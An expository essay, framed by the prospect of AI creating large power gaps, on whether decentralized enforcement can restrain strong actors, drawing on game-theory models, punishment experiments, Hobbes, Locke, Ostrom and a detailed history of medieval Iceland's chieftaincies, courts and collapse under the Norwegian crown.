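# Can rules be enforced without a central authority when AI makes some actors far stronger than others?

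## The question and the terms needed to follow it

In decentralized enforcement, the parties themselves, their allies or hired helpers punish rule-breakers, and no single body is entitled to compel everyone. Most people now live under a state that claims that right, but law has also existed without one. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) counts medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California, the merchant guilds of medieval Europe and modern international trade among the settings where legal order apparently did without a central enforcer. Whether such enforcement can hold a very strong party to the rules is an old question, and it has become a practical one again because AI may make some states, companies and groups far stronger than the rest.

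Suppose a rich neighbour drives off a farmer's cattle. The neighbour has thirty armed followers, and the farmer has two sons. Everyone in the district agrees that this was theft, but there is no constable to call. The local court can find the neighbour guilty but has nobody to send to recover the cattle.

### Who can punish

The farmer can act alone if he has enough force to take the cattle back, or can withhold something the neighbour wants, and if he can survive the reprisal. People in his position tend not to try, at least not openly. In the laboratory game reported in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), strong players punished their partners more often than weak players did and preferred weak targets, while weak players held back when the partner was strong. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily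 life* (2020) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. When the offender had more power than they did, people confronted the offender less and relied more on gossip and avoidance. The people in these studies were not facing thirty armed men, a threat that would presumably make the weak even more reluctant to punish openly.

The farmer's kin and other neighbours can join him. They need to agree that the neighbour did wrong, and they need to turn out at the same time, since the neighbour's followers could otherwise beat them one household at a time. A group of weaker parties that act together to punish or stop a stronger one is called a balancing coalition. The farmer can instead hire an enforcer. He then has to pay the fee, find someone stronger than the neighbour, and have some reason to believe that the enforcer will leave afterwards.

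Everyone in the district can also act against the neighbour without weapons, by refusing to buy his wool or bring in his harvest. This works only if they have reliable news of who did what and other people to trade with, and if the neighbour needs what they withhold. Refusal depends on exit, the ability of a follower, client or trading partner to leave one protector or partner for another. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* points out that people who withdraw from a cheat stop the exploitation but also lose whatever they gained from cooperating.

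A power asymmetry is a difference in the ability of parties to win a conflict or impose costs on one another. It always depends on who stands on each side. The neighbour and his followers outnumber the farmer's household by about ten to one, but fifteen such households would field forty-five men against thirty-one. If numbers decided fights, the district would be the stronger party whenever it marched together. (Numbers alone often do not decide them, which is why mathematical models of conflict treat the effect of an advantage as a variable.)

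A sovereign is a body that can compel every other party in a territory and that none of them can compel. A polycentric legal order is a legal system with several independent centres that make, judge or enforce rules, and no final authority above them. It may have courts, even respected ones. A federation with a supreme court and an army to back it also has many centres, but it doesn't qualify because it has a sovereign. Many scholars use "polycentric" more loosely. *Polycentrism* (Gadinger and Scholte, 2023) applies the word to nearly everything that now regulates social life, from governments to technical standards and algorithms, and lists about two dozen rival labels, including "patchwork" and "new medievalism". The narrow sense is more useful here because the issue is who can make a strong party obey.

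### Why allies hold back

How many people have to join a punishment depends on how much the offender gains from the offence. Hadfield and Weingast work this out for a seller with two buyers. In every period each buyer pays a price P in advance, and delivering the goods costs the seller c. By cheating one buyer, the seller saves c at once. A buyer who then boycotts for one period deprives the seller of the profit on that sale, P − c, which counts for somewhat less because it lies in the future. A discount factor δ, a number below 1, captures this. One buyer's boycott therefore deters cheating only if

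c < δ(P − c),

and a boycott by both buyers deters it if

c < 2δ(P − c).

If the price is 100, the discount factor is 0.9 and the seller's cost is 55, the seller gains 55 by cheating. The seller loses 40.5 if only the cheated buyer boycotts, which is too little to deter cheating, but loses 81 if a second buyer joins. If the cost rises to 70, cheating gains the seller 70 and a boycott by two buyers takes away only 54, so a third buyer is needed to deter it. The coalition therefore has to be larger when the offender has more to gain.

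The ally, however, has a reason not to boycott. Nobody cheated her, and by boycotting she gives up a purchase that was worth more to her than its price. Each ally gains if the others do the punishing instead. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem, to distinguish it from the original temptation to break the rule. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that cooperators who leave the punishment to others do better than those who punish, mainly because punishing takes effort and risks retaliation. Over time punishers become scarce, and the rule-breakers come back.

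An experiment in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* reduces the problem to four people with equal sums of money. One of them can steal half of what each of the others has. Any victim can then pay a fee to restore everyone's money, but if nobody pays, the thief keeps the stolen money. Suppose each person starts with 20 and the fee is 4. If one victim pays, she ends with 16 and the other two victims with 20. If nobody pays, the victims end with 10 each and the thief with 50. Each victim wants someone to pay but would prefer that another victim did. In the first fifteen rounds, a thief whose victims reclaimed the money only had to return it, so a failed theft cost the thief nothing. From the sixteenth round, the thief also had to pay a penalty.

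One punisher is enough in that game, but not against a strong offender. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the boycott works only if both buyers join, so neither can leave the punishing to the other, and each has to worry about whether the other will take part. A buyer therefore punishes to show that collective punishment is still worth her while. If she stays out once, the other buyer concludes that the arrangement is finished, and both lose its protection. The buyers also need a shared public judgment on whether the seller did wrong. A court, a guild or the village elders can supply it without any power to enforce it, provided that the rulings are general, stable, impersonal and open to everyone's complaints.

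This proves that such an order is possible under favourable conditions. The two buyers are alike, each knows that she is indispensable, and the seller cannot retaliate against a boycotter. Conditions in the farmer's district are less favourable. Eleven of the fifteen households would be enough to outnumber the neighbour, so four can stay at home, and every household would like to be one of the four. The neighbour can also break the coalition without a fight by bribing or frightening five households.

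One apparent solution is to pay a specialist to punish. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, gave groups of players a leader who could punish any follower, using money the followers chose to pool. But followers can free-ride on that payment too. Outside a laboratory, another problem is that a leader who can punish every follower, and whom the followers cannot punish even together, is a small-scale sovereign.

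### Four outcomes

People who disagree about whether a stateless order worked often have different outcomes in mind. In the best outcome, the order survives and protects the weak. The farmer gets his cattle or their value back, or the neighbour leaves the cattle alone because he expects he would have to return or pay for them.

An order can also survive among the strong at the expense of the weak. The district's big men follow the rules with each other because each can hurt the rest, while farmers lose cattle and have no remedy. This is easy to mistake for success, because courts still meet, big men still pay each other compensation, and chroniclers record their disputes rather than the farmers'. The test is whether a weak party with a good case against a strong one can get a remedy.

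Alternatively, one member, or a few together, may come to dominate. Domination means being able to break the rules against others without being punished. It can fall short of sovereignty, because a man whom nobody dares to punish may still be unable to make everyone pay him taxes.

Finally, an outsider may absorb the order, as when a foreign king takes over the district and sends his own officers. This may happen because the order was weak inside or simply because the king's army was large, and the two causes call for different conclusions. The farmer may even be better off if the king's officers recover his cattle. One society can pass through all four conditions, so a judgment about it must specify the time and the victim.

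### Hobbes, Locke and Ostrom

The classic case for a sovereign comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in the chapter "Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery" of *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or "by confederacy with others". Everyone therefore has hopes of winning and reasons to fear, and people fight for gain, safety and reputation. He thinks the reasonable precaution is to strike early and master others until no remaining power is a danger. Without a common power over them all, people live in a war of every man against every man, in which nothing is unjust because there is no law. Promises do not help, since, as he writes later in the book, "covenants without the sword are but words". Because the equality he describes rests partly on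 confederacy, the argument changes if someone becomes too strong for any confederacy to defeat. Hobbes also admits an exception for kings, who have no common power over them and face each other like gladiators, but avoid the misery of war between individuals because they protect their subjects' industry.

A generation later, John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people without a government still have a law, the law of nature, and that each of them may punish anyone who breaks it, severely enough to make the offence "an ill bargain to the offender". The victim may also demand reparation, and anyone who finds the claim just may help to collect it. Locke grants that people judge badly in their own cases, too gently for their friends and too harshly for their enemies, and he accepts government as the remedy, but not every kind of government. An absolute monarch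 also judges his own case, and he commands a multitude while nobody is entitled to question him. Locke thinks people are better off without a government, where a bad judge must answer to the rest of mankind, than under such a monarch. Even so, in the extract *Of Property and Government* he calls property in that condition "very unsafe, very unsecure". His argument establishes who has the right to punish but leaves open whether they have the strength, which is what the farmer lacked.

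The political scientist Elinor Ostrom doubted Hobbes on the evidence. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1991), written with James Walker and Roy Gardner, borrows his phrase for its title and points to fishers, irrigators and herders who watch each other and punish those who break their agreements, without an outside enforcer. Their laboratory study of the same title (1992) had players share a resource that they were tempted to overuse. When players could pay to fine each other but could not talk, the fines cost more than they gained. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned about 90 percent of the best possible return, even after paying the fines. Such arrangements can also survive inequality. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner, 1993) studied irrigation systems where farmers near the source can take water before it reaches those downstream.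 If the upstream farmers need the others' labour to maintain the canals, they have a reason to share the water, and both groups can gain by bargaining. But the upstream farmers' advantage was their place on a canal, and most of these communities lived inside states, so a farmer who used it to take up arms against the village would usually have faced a government as well.

### What the historical cases can bear

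A historical case tests the question if the parties recognized common rules, had no sovereign over them, and became markedly unequal in power while someone was keeping records. Medieval Iceland fits well. Medieval merchants and city clans, the states that faced would-be conquerors, Somalia since 1991, and the modern trade system fit roughly. They differ enough in scale and weapons that a pattern common to them would be informative.

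The known stateless orders are still few, and they are not a random sample. Those that a neighbour absorbed early left few traces, so the famous ones may be famous because they were remote or lucky. Much of the writing about them was done long afterwards or by the winning side. Modern authors are selective too. Those who think the state is dispensable tend to emphasise the long peaceful stretches, and those who think it is necessary the collapse, even when both are describing the same place. Iceland's order lasted some three hundred years and ended under a Norwegian king, and both facts count as evidence.

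For these reasons, we can't calculate a success rate from such cases. They can show the sequence of events, including who punished whom, what the punishers lost by it, and what had changed by the time they stopped. How long an order lasted is weak evidence unless we know when its members became unequal. If farmers of similar means live peacefully for two centuries before one household can field thirty men, those centuries are evidence about equals, and the period relevant to this question starts when that household gains its advantage.

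## How Iceland enforced law without a ruler, 930 to about 1180

Settlers, mostly from Norway, took land in Iceland between about 870 and 930. They found the island uninhabited, lived on scattered livestock farms, and built no towns. From about 930 they had a common law and a national assembly, but until 1262 nobody in the country could compel everyone else to obey either.

### Chieftains, assemblies and courts

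The main office was the chieftaincy (*goðorð*). Its holder helped to make the law, appointed judges and protected his followers. Kerekes and Williamson, in *Discovering Law*, describe the office as private property that its owner could sell, give away, share or leave to an heir. There were 36 at first. When the Icelanders divided the country into quarters in about 965, they added three in the north, which made 39.

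Every independent farmer had to attach himself to a chieftain, and his household followed him. The two men declared the tie in public, and either could end it publicly before witnesses. The farmer could choose only a chieftain from his own quarter, unless the law council allowed a chieftain from another quarter to accept him (Gogłoza 2018, *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*).

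Each May, three neighbouring chieftains held a local assembly, where each named twelve farmers to judge cases. In June the chieftains and some of their followers met for two weeks at the Althing, the national assembly. Its law council amended old laws and made new ones, and only the council's 48 chieftains could vote. The council elected the lawspeaker, the only national official, for a three-year term. He recited a third of the laws each year but had no power to enforce them.

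The Althing also had a court for each quarter, which heard cases that a local assembly could not decide and cases between people from different assemblies. The holders of the 36 original chieftaincies each nominated four farmers as judges. These 144 men drew lots for which court to join, so a chieftain could not choose where his nominees sat. A verdict needed 31 of a court's 36 judges, so six could block it. In about 1005 the Icelanders added a Fifth Court, which could decide these deadlocked cases by a simple majority.

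At about the same time, according to the sagas, the Icelanders banned the duel. Until then, a man who feared an unjust judgment could challenge his opponent to single combat. Neff (1982), in *Parties to Court Actions in Saga Age Iceland, 930-1030 AD*, doubts that duelling helped ordinary farmers much, since it favoured experienced fighters. The new court gave a frustrated litigant another place to take his case, but like the older courts it had no officers to carry out its judgments.

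### How a case ran

Suppose the farmer whose rich neighbour drove off his cattle had lived in twelfth-century Iceland, and the neighbour followed a different chieftain. The farmer would have gone first to his own chieftain. Sigurðsson explains in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* that the chieftain had to help whether or not the farmer's case was sound, because if he refused, all his other followers would learn not to count on him. The quarrel then usually became one between the two chieftains, according to the article *Goðar og bændur* ("Chieftains and Farmers", 1972). The farmer's side would begin a lawsuit by summoning the neighbour or by announcing the charge at the Althing.

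At this point mediators usually stepped in, arranged a truce and pressed both sides to accept arbitration. The parties shook hands on it, and each side normally named the same number of arbitrators. If there were only two and they disagreed, they drew lots to decide which of them would rule. Arbitrators could impose only fines unless the parties had agreed beforehand to allow harsher penalties. There was no fixed scale of fines, so the neighbour might have to pay for the insult as well as the cattle.

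If arbitration failed, the case could go to court, where the penalty might be outlawry. A lesser outlaw had to leave Iceland for three years. Anyone could kill a full outlaw without owing compensation, and nobody was allowed to shelter him or help him leave the country. After either sentence, a confiscation court met to value and distribute the outlaw's property. The winner of the case had to carry out the judgment himself and keep the outlaw's friends from helping the outlaw. Outlawry made punishment easier, but it did not oblige anyone to attack a man with thirty armed followers.

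Court judgments were especially hard to enforce between equals. In about 1157 two chieftains, Einarr Þorgilsson and Hvamm-Sturla, fell out over the paternity of a child born to Einarr's sister. Courts eventually sentenced both men to three years' exile, and each confiscated the other's property. The following year Einarr looted and burned Sturla's farm on his way to the Althing. The conflict lasted about fourteen years and led to a battle, which Einarr lost. It ended in 1172, when the two most powerful chieftains in the country, Jón Loptsson and Gizurr Hallsson, gave a ruling that satisfied both Einarr and Sturla.

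In about 1180, Jón Loptsson also settled a quarrel that began when the wife of another chieftain, Páll Sölvason, tried to gouge out one of Sturla's eyes and wounded his face. Páll's side granted Sturla self-judgement, the right to set his own compensation, which by custom a man was supposed to use with restraint. Sturla demanded the value of 240 cows. Páll refused and turned to Jón, who made Sturla lower his demand but also gave him gifts and offered to foster Sturla's son. Sturla could accept the final sum, the value of 30 cows, without humiliation, but he accepted it partly because Jón was stronger than he was. Sigurðsson thinks that arbitrators were careful because they might face a similar ruling themselves one day. That prospect would restrain a man like Jón only as long as he could imagine losing a case.

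Arbitration could settle even a dispute that divided the whole country. In 999 or 1000 the Christians and heathens at the Althing declared themselves under separate laws. Both sides then pledged to accept the decision of the lawspeaker Þorgeirr, who was a heathen. He ruled that everyone should be baptised but could still eat horsemeat and abandon unwanted infants.

Sigurðsson concludes that arbitration settled almost all major disputes, and that chieftains used the courts mainly to put pressure on opponents. Violence is more prominent in older counts by the philologist Andreas Heusler, reported by Neff, who found 297 acts of vengeance, 104 arbitrations and 119 court actions in the sagas. Judges decided 50 of the court actions, fewer than half, while the parties settled 60 and violence stopped 9. Storytellers presumably preferred to tell of killings rather than payments, so the real share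 of vengeance was probably smaller.

### Claims that could change hands

A victim who was too weak to pursue a case could transfer it to someone stronger, who prosecuted it and collected the compensation. The economist David Friedman emphasized this rule in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), where he wrote that Iceland's institutions "might almost have been invented by a mad economist" to test how far markets could replace government. He argued that competition protected the weak in two ways. A strong man could profit by buying a poor man's claim, so an offender could not assume that a weak victim's case would go unprosecuted. And a chieftain who served his followers badly could lose them to a rival, which would take away most of the value of his office.

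To illustrate the first mechanism, suppose a thief owes his victim 30 cows, and collecting them would cost a strong man the equivalent of 10 cows in men and risk. The strong man gains if he buys the claim for less than 20. The victim may get nearly 20 if several strong men compete for the claim, but may have to give it away if only one wants it. The thief pays 30 in either case, so theft is still deterred even when the victim gets nothing. But if the thief is so powerful that collecting would cost 40, nobody will buy the claim. The rule therefore protects a weak person much better against an ordinary offender than against the strongest man in the district, unless that man's rivals have their own reasons to fight him.

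A farmer could also lose more by getting help with a lawsuit than he stood to win in compensation. Neff finds that some people unjustly grew rich by helping others with their lawsuits. In *Vápnfirðinga saga*, two farmers, Þórðr and Þormóðr, quarrel over a wood. Þórðr's chieftain, Brodd-Helgi, takes over both the dispute and Þórðr's property. Þormóðr's chieftain, Geitir, encourages him to sue, and the quarrel becomes a contest between the two chieftains. When Þormóðr's party comes to deliver the summons, Helgi attacks it and kills several men, including Þormóðr.

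The story comes from the family sagas, which later Icelanders wrote about the period from roughly 930 to 1030, and it may be partly invented. But Karlsson (1972) concludes from the sagas about the twelfth century that disputants then also did better with powerful supporters than with a just cause.

### Whether farmers could leave

Friedman's second mechanism depends on farmers being able to change chieftain, and Karlsson doubts that this right meant much in practice. In the twelfth-century sagas he found only one farmer who had changed voluntarily. Even a farmer who followed another chieftain depended on the one who lived nearby for defence against robbers, and some chieftains refused to let men they could not rely on live in their district. In *Was Iceland the Galapagos of Germanic Political Culture?*, Karlsson (2009) remarks that his earlier article had faithfully followed a trend of its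 time, as historians from the 1960s were turning against an older picture of Iceland as a democracy in which farmers elected their leaders. He still agrees that chieftains sometimes drove out neighbours they disliked.

One recorded change is weak evidence for either side. Saga authors wrote about feuds and had little reason to mention a farmer who quietly changed his allegiance. The right could also have restrained chieftains even if farmers rarely used it, as long as chieftains feared they would. Sigurðsson thinks they did, and that this fear is why they took up their followers' cases. The historian Jesse Byock, whom Kerekes and Williamson quote, adds that each chieftain's autumn assembly noted which followers had defected during the summer's disputes, which would have been pointless if nobody ever did. Karlsson's argument about protection is harder to answer, because a distant chieftain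 could accept a farmer's allegiance but could hardly arrive in time to save his cattle.

Farmers who were free to change protectors did not necessarily choose the fairest one. Those who feared violence had reason to join whoever was best at it, so their freedom to leave could widen a gap in power instead of limiting it. In the saga, Geitir's men warn him that his followers are moving to Brodd-Helgi, who has just killed a summoning party, and Geitir's side stops Helgi only by killing him.

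Tenants had less freedom than owners. A tenant whose landlord was also his chieftain could lose his farm, and sometimes his livestock, if he changed chieftain. Gogłoza reports that historians disagree about how many people were in this position. Orri Vésteinsson estimates that there were 2,500 farm leases in the twelfth century and considers the tenants "not politically free in anything but the most technical sense". Sigurðsson estimates that even in the thirteenth century the proportion of tenants to owners was no more than 25 percent, and he thinks the tenants were fairly independent. If Vésteinsson is right, Friedman's competition for followers was largely a competition for landowners. On Sigurðsson's estimate, it would have included many more farmers, although the richest tenth or so would still have mattered most to a chieftain.

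### Who had a voice, and who had a remedy

The best figure for the number of full participants comes from Bishop Gizur's count at the end of the eleventh century. He found 38 "hundreds" of farmers with enough property to owe the assembly tax. A hundred probably meant 120, which gives 4,560 farmers. Byock (2021), in *Viking Age Iceland*, estimates the total population at 60,000 to 70,000, but warns that all such totals are guesses. They rest on an assumed ten to twenty people per farm and on a comparison with better figures from the seventeenth century. If the population was 60,000, about one Icelander in thirteen was a fully qualified farmer.

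Most of the others were family members, labourers and dependants in the farmers' households. They could not choose a chieftain, and as a rule they took no part in assemblies, though a farmer could send one of them in his place. Women had narrower rights to bring lawsuits than men. An adult without land had to join a household. According to Gogłoza, other people could drive a homeless man out of the neighbourhood, castrate him or even kill him without legal liability. Slaves had no political rights. Gogłoza thinks that lifelong slavery probably ended by the middle of the eleventh century, although debt slavery continued, while *From Slaveholders to Landowners* (2005) argues that slavery lasted into the twelfth.

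Iceland without a ruler was probably no more violent than comparable places with one. Friedman supported his favourable view of Iceland with an estimate that killings in its most violent period were about as frequent as in the modern United States. *Coercion, vengeance, feud and accommodation* (Firth 2012) finds that homicide rates in late twelfth-century Iceland were similar to those in rural medieval Europe. *Big Viking families nurtured murder*, in Science News, reports that about 18 percent of the men named in the sagas were murdered, but that figure is a poor guide to the rate in the whole population because people often got into a saga by killing someone or dying violently.

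An average rate does not show whether the strong could kill with impunity. Firth finds that in the family sagas, farmers who killed had to flee or faced outlawry or death. Chieftains who started a killing sometimes escaped justice, though most ended up in a feud. The study described in Science News found that men who had killed five or more times had the largest advantage over their victims in number of relatives, and the researchers think this deterred revenge. A farmer with a good case against another farmer had a reasonable chance of a remedy if his chieftain was active. Against a chieftain, he needed another chieftain willing to fight, and if the offender was his own chieftain, he had to find a new protector first.

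### What kept power dispersed

No single chieftain could dominate the country in this period. If the 4,560 farmers had divided evenly among 39 chieftaincies, each would have had about 117, and an ambitious chieftain would have faced opponents roughly as strong as himself. Real followings were certainly unequal, but turning an advantage into lasting control was expensive, and the office seems to have brought in little money, though the evidence for this is indirect. A chieftain could require one in nine of his taxpaying followers to accompany him to the Althing, and the tax he collected from those who stayed at home went to those who travelled. He also had to attract followers with feasts, gifts and help in their disputes. Farmers could also rely on their local districts, which were independent of the chieftains. These districts cared for the poor and repaid half the loss to a member who had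 lost more than a quarter of his herd to disease. Vésteinsson (1996) argues in *The Christianisation of Iceland* that involvement with the church later helped chieftains accumulate more power.

A chieftain's followers lived among those of his rivals rather than in a territory he ruled, and many farmers were friends of one chieftain and relatives or friends of another. When two chieftains quarrelled, farmers with ties to both could not support one without betraying the other, so they had a strong interest in a settlement. In *Ljósvetninga saga* a group of them explain, "we are friends of both and are obliged to intervene". Their mediation depended on loyalties that crossed the lines between the two sides, not on unusual kindness or courage. Karlsson's evidence qualifies this picture, since chieftains already had areas where everyone had to respect their will. As their control of those areas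 grew firmer, fewer farmers would have had ties to both sides.

Iceland was also a long way from any king. Elsewhere, according to *Was Iceland the Galapagos*, kings had removed chieftains of this kind so completely that written sources hardly mention them. Karlsson argues that Iceland remained an exception less because of its people's ideals than because the Atlantic's waves and westerly winds kept royal armies away for more than three centuries. The Icelanders therefore did not need a war leader, who might have kept his army after the danger had passed. A chieftain who was losing a feud also had no king nearby to ask for help. In the thirteenth century, however, when a few families had gathered most of the chieftaincies, their leaders turned to the king of Norway.

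## How Icelandic chieftaincies merged and the order ended, about 1180 to 1264

Icelandic law provided for 39 chieftaincies. Antonsson writes in *History* that three men held them all by the late 1250s. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler. Historians dispute the starting figure. Karlsson thinks there were 36 to 39 chieftaincies for most of the period. Sigurðsson, who found many more named in the sagas, proposes 50 to 60 until the middle of the eleventh century and a gradual fall after that. If Sigurðsson is right, the mergers around 1200 only sped up a decline that had been going on for generations.

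By the early thirteenth century, a handful of families held most of the chieftaincies. *Creating at the Margins* (2009) reports that Karlsson lists seven family domains, whose number then shrank. Durrenberger's *Chiefly Comsumption in Commonwealth Iceland* says five families were in control by the middle of the century. But members of a family did not always act together, and the wars of the 1220s and 1230s were largely fought within one family.

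Bishop Gizur's count of farmers gives a rough idea of how many more men a chieftain could lead after these mergers. Vésteinsson reports that the bishop counted twelve hundreds in the northern quarter, or 1,440 farmers if a hundred was 120. The quarter had twelve chieftaincies, so twelve equal chieftains would each have led 120 farmers. After 1238, Kolbeinn Arnórsson alone ruled the whole quarter.

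### The tithe and the church farms

An influential explanation of the mergers begins with the tithe, Iceland's first real tax, which the Althing accepted in 1096 or 1097. Every year, a farmer above a certain level of wealth paid 1 percent of the value of everything he owned. A quarter of the payment went to the bishop and a quarter to the local poor. The other half went to the owner of the local church, usually a chieftain or prosperous farmer who had the church on his own land, to maintain the building and support a priest.

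Vésteinsson traces the tithe explanation to two twentieth-century scholars, Sigurður Nordal and Björn Þorsteinsson. A chieftain could stop paying tithe on his farm by giving it to his own church, yet still live there and collect tithe from his neighbours. Björn Þorsteinsson believed that chieftains bought land with the profits, turning a country of roughly equal farmers into one of landlords and tenants, which the old constitution no longer suited.

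Church owners probably made modest profits. Suppose a church served 14 farms, about the average in the western quarter in the fourteenth century, and each farmer owned property worth 50 cows. Together the farmers would pay the value of 7 cows a year. The church owner would get half of that, 3.5 cows, and would have to support the priest and maintain the church from it. By comparison, Hvamm-Sturla had once demanded 240 cows for a wound to his face.

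The dates also make it difficult to explain the concentration of power by the tithe. Nearly a century separates the tithe from the regional lordships of the 1180s and 1190s. Vésteinsson thinks that church owners may have needed much of that time to get their half of the tithe paid, because some neighbours lived too far away to attend church and others did not want to become another man's tithe-payers. Payment seems to have become firmly established by the end of the twelfth century, and in a few places perhaps not until the middle of the thirteenth. At first the tithe may even have spread power more widely, since it allowed many more farmers to hire priests and compete for influence. In at least one district, power had concentrated too early for the tithe to be the cause, since Bishop Gizur's family, the Haukdælir, seem to have already controlled Árnesþing in the south in the eleventh century.

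Vésteinsson still considers the tithe important, but for a different reason. A chieftain's power had depended on personal ties, which his heir had to rebuild. The tithe created ties between farms and churches. Whoever took over a farm in a church's district paid that church, and whoever took over the church farm received the payments, regardless of their personal relations. A family with the right church could therefore pass on a following along with the land. This explanation fits the dates much better, because such ties would have strengthened gradually as payment became regular. It also suggests a limit on the farmer's freedom to leave, since he could not move his farm out of the district even if he renounced his chieftain before witnesses.

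Terrain affected how large such a following could grow. The southern plain had perhaps 700 independent farms and few natural barriers except rivers, and the great southern families rose early. The four large valley systems in the north each had 200 to 400 farms, with mountains on either side. Vésteinsson finds no family dominating any of them until about 1200, although northern chieftains owned churches too.

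### Regional lords and the ban on priests

One of the first regional lords appeared in Eyjafjörðr, in the north. By 1190, according to Jakobsson's *From Charismatic Power to State Power* (2016), Guðmundr Þorvaldsson had gained control of two chieftaincies there. Three chieftaincies normally made up a spring assembly, so he could presumably name 24 of its 36 judges. He then abolished the assembly on the pretext that it led to conflict, and presented himself as a better guarantor of peace. Nobody reversed the change, and a single lord ruled the district from then on. A farmer with a complaint against that lord no longer had a local court to take it to.

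In the same year the archbishop of Niðaróss in Norway, whose province included Iceland, forbade priests to hold secular offices such as chieftaincies. Jakobsson estimates that almost half of Iceland's chieftains were priests in 1143, and Vésteinsson thinks a majority were. Men from chieftain families now had to choose between becoming priests and becoming chieftains.

Some priests gave their chieftaincies to men who were already gathering them, and Vésteinsson's family histories include two such gifts. The priest Jón Ketilsson, who died in 1192, gave his chieftaincy to his cousin Guðmundr, who had abolished the assembly. In the west, the priest Þorgils of Skarð gave his share of his family's chieftaincy to one of Hvamm-Sturla's sons in 1198. Another priest, Magnús of Hjarðarholt, had given his church farm to a second son the year before. When Sturla died in 1183, he was only one chieftain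 among many, and these sons were still very young. Their mother obtained a chieftaincy for the eldest through her relationship with its holder. By the end of the century the brothers, known as the Sturlungs, were building a regional lordship of their own.

The ban probably helped the Sturlungs more than it helped lords elsewhere, since a few families already dominated the south and east before 1190. Vésteinsson also finds that by the later twelfth century most chieftains had stopped ordaining the sons they expected to succeed them, and that some families turned to the church because they were losing the contest for power. Einarr Þorgilsson, Sturla's old enemy, died in 1185, five years before the ban, and his family's chieftaincy ended with him. His nephews were priests, and the archbishop's letter kept families in that position from regaining power.

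The new lords took more from farmers than the old chieftains had. They collected tolls in sheep and cheese, and the greatest of them kept permanent armed retinues. They also claimed responsibility for peace in their territories. In earlier work that Antonsson summarises, Jakobsson suggests they borrowed this idea from the Christian kings of Europe, and that it made gathering power look virtuous. But a lord had little direct control outside his home area. Lesser leaders had given up their say at the Althing and accepted his lead in national politics, but Vésteinsson thinks many of them controlled their own districts more firmly than their fathers had.

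### The Sturlung wars, 1220 to 1246

By 1220 a few families controlled most of the country. The Sturlungs were the most prominent, and for almost two decades they competed mainly with each other. Snorri Sturluson, the poet and historian, was the son whom Jón Loptsson had fostered after the quarrel of about 1180. In 1218 Snorri went to Norway, where Earl Skúli was planning an expedition against Iceland because Jón's descendants had clashed with Norwegian merchants. Snorri talked the earl out of it by promising to settle the matter himself as the king's representative. He came home a royal vassal and used the position mainly to increase his own power.

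Snorri and one of his brothers then tried to take the old family chieftaincy from their nephew, Sturla Sighvatsson. The relatives fought mostly through allies. In 1228 Sturla's allies killed Snorri's son-in-law. The dead man's sons attacked Sturla's farm, but he was away with most of his retinue, so they killed and maimed women and the weaker men who had stayed behind. Sturla killed the sons in 1232.

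The next year Sturla travelled to Rome to atone for an attack on a bishop. On the way home he visited King Hákon of Norway and offered to pacify Iceland for him. According to Jakobsson, Sturla hoped to become its sole ruler as the king's official. He began in 1236 by moving against Snorri's son, and both father and son left the country. In 1238 he tricked Gizurr Þorvaldsson, a southern leader, into a meeting, took him prisoner and made him swear allegiance. Gizurr was a grandson of Gizurr Hallsson, who had helped to settle the long feud of 1172.

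Sturla's advance led rival chieftains to ally against him. Gizurr's captors let him go, and he joined forces with Kolbeinn Arnórsson, a young chieftain from Skagafjörðr who resented the dominance of Sturla's father in the north. In August 1238 they defeated the Sturlungs at Örlygsstaðir, where each side had a thousand men or more. Over fifty men died, including Sturla and his father.

The coalition had stopped a man who was close to ruling the country, but it did not restore the old order. Kolbeinn kept the whole north for himself. Because so few men held power, two leaders could form the coalition without having to persuade twenty or thirty chieftains to march together. For the same reason, either of the two could become the next threat to everyone else.

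Snorri returned to Iceland in 1239 although the king had ordered him to stay in Norway. Skúli rebelled at about the same time. The king distrusted Snorri because he was Skúli's friend, and wrote to Gizurr about Snorri's treachery. Gizurr was also a royal retainer, and he had killed the king's last representative. Jakobsson thinks Gizurr saw a chance to redeem himself. Gizurr's agents killed Snorri in September 1241.

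A year later Sturla's brother Þórðr kakali came home from the king's service and rallied the family's old followers in the west. He collected a fleet and fought Kolbeinn at sea in 1244. Kolbeinn won but lost more men than Þórðr, and he died in 1245. Þórðr defeated and killed Kolbeinn's successor at Haugsnes the next year, in a battle where about a hundred people died. Þórðr now ruled the north, and Gizurr opposed him from the south.

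### The king as arbitrator

Earlier Icelanders would have looked for mediators at this point, and mediators had settled worse conflicts. In 1120 a court outlawed the chieftain Þorgils Oddason, who had cut off a finger of his opponent Hafliði at the Althing. Þorgils had so many followers that Hafliði could not confiscate his property. Both men brought large forces to the next Althing, but the bishop and others made peace between them. Þorgils let Hafliði set the compensation and paid the enormous amount in full.

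A quarrel between two leading chieftains could also go to a third who was at least as strong, as one did in 1172. By 1246, no layman outside the quarrel between Þórðr and Gizurr was strong enough to make them accept a ruling, though churchmen could still carry messages and arrange truces. Since both men were retainers of King Hákon, they sailed to Norway and asked him to decide.

Hákon chose Þórðr and sent him back in 1247 to make the Icelanders subjects of the crown. For the next three years Þórðr controlled most of the country and came nearer to winning than any other chieftain, but he held it on the king's behalf. Hákon summoned Þórðr to Norway after a bishop complained that the chieftain was working only for himself. Þórðr went, and he died there in 1256.

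The king next divided the task among three Icelanders, including Gizurr, but none of them managed it. In 1253 a follower of Þórðr burned down Gizurr's farm and killed his wife and three sons. A second agent died of wounds from a battle in 1255. The third, Þorgils Böðvarsson, claimed Eyjafjörðr as the king's representative, but Þórðr's sister claimed it as her brother's heir. In 1258 her son-in-law, Þorvarðr Þórarinsson, killed Þorgils.

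The two sides agreed to let a panel under an abbot settle the killing, but the panel never met. In 1259 Þorgils's relatives prosecuted Þorvarðr at the Althing and won. The conviction did him little lasting harm, since in the 1270s he was one of the king's two most important officials in Iceland. The courts could still convict a great lord, but his usefulness to the king now mattered more than the verdict.

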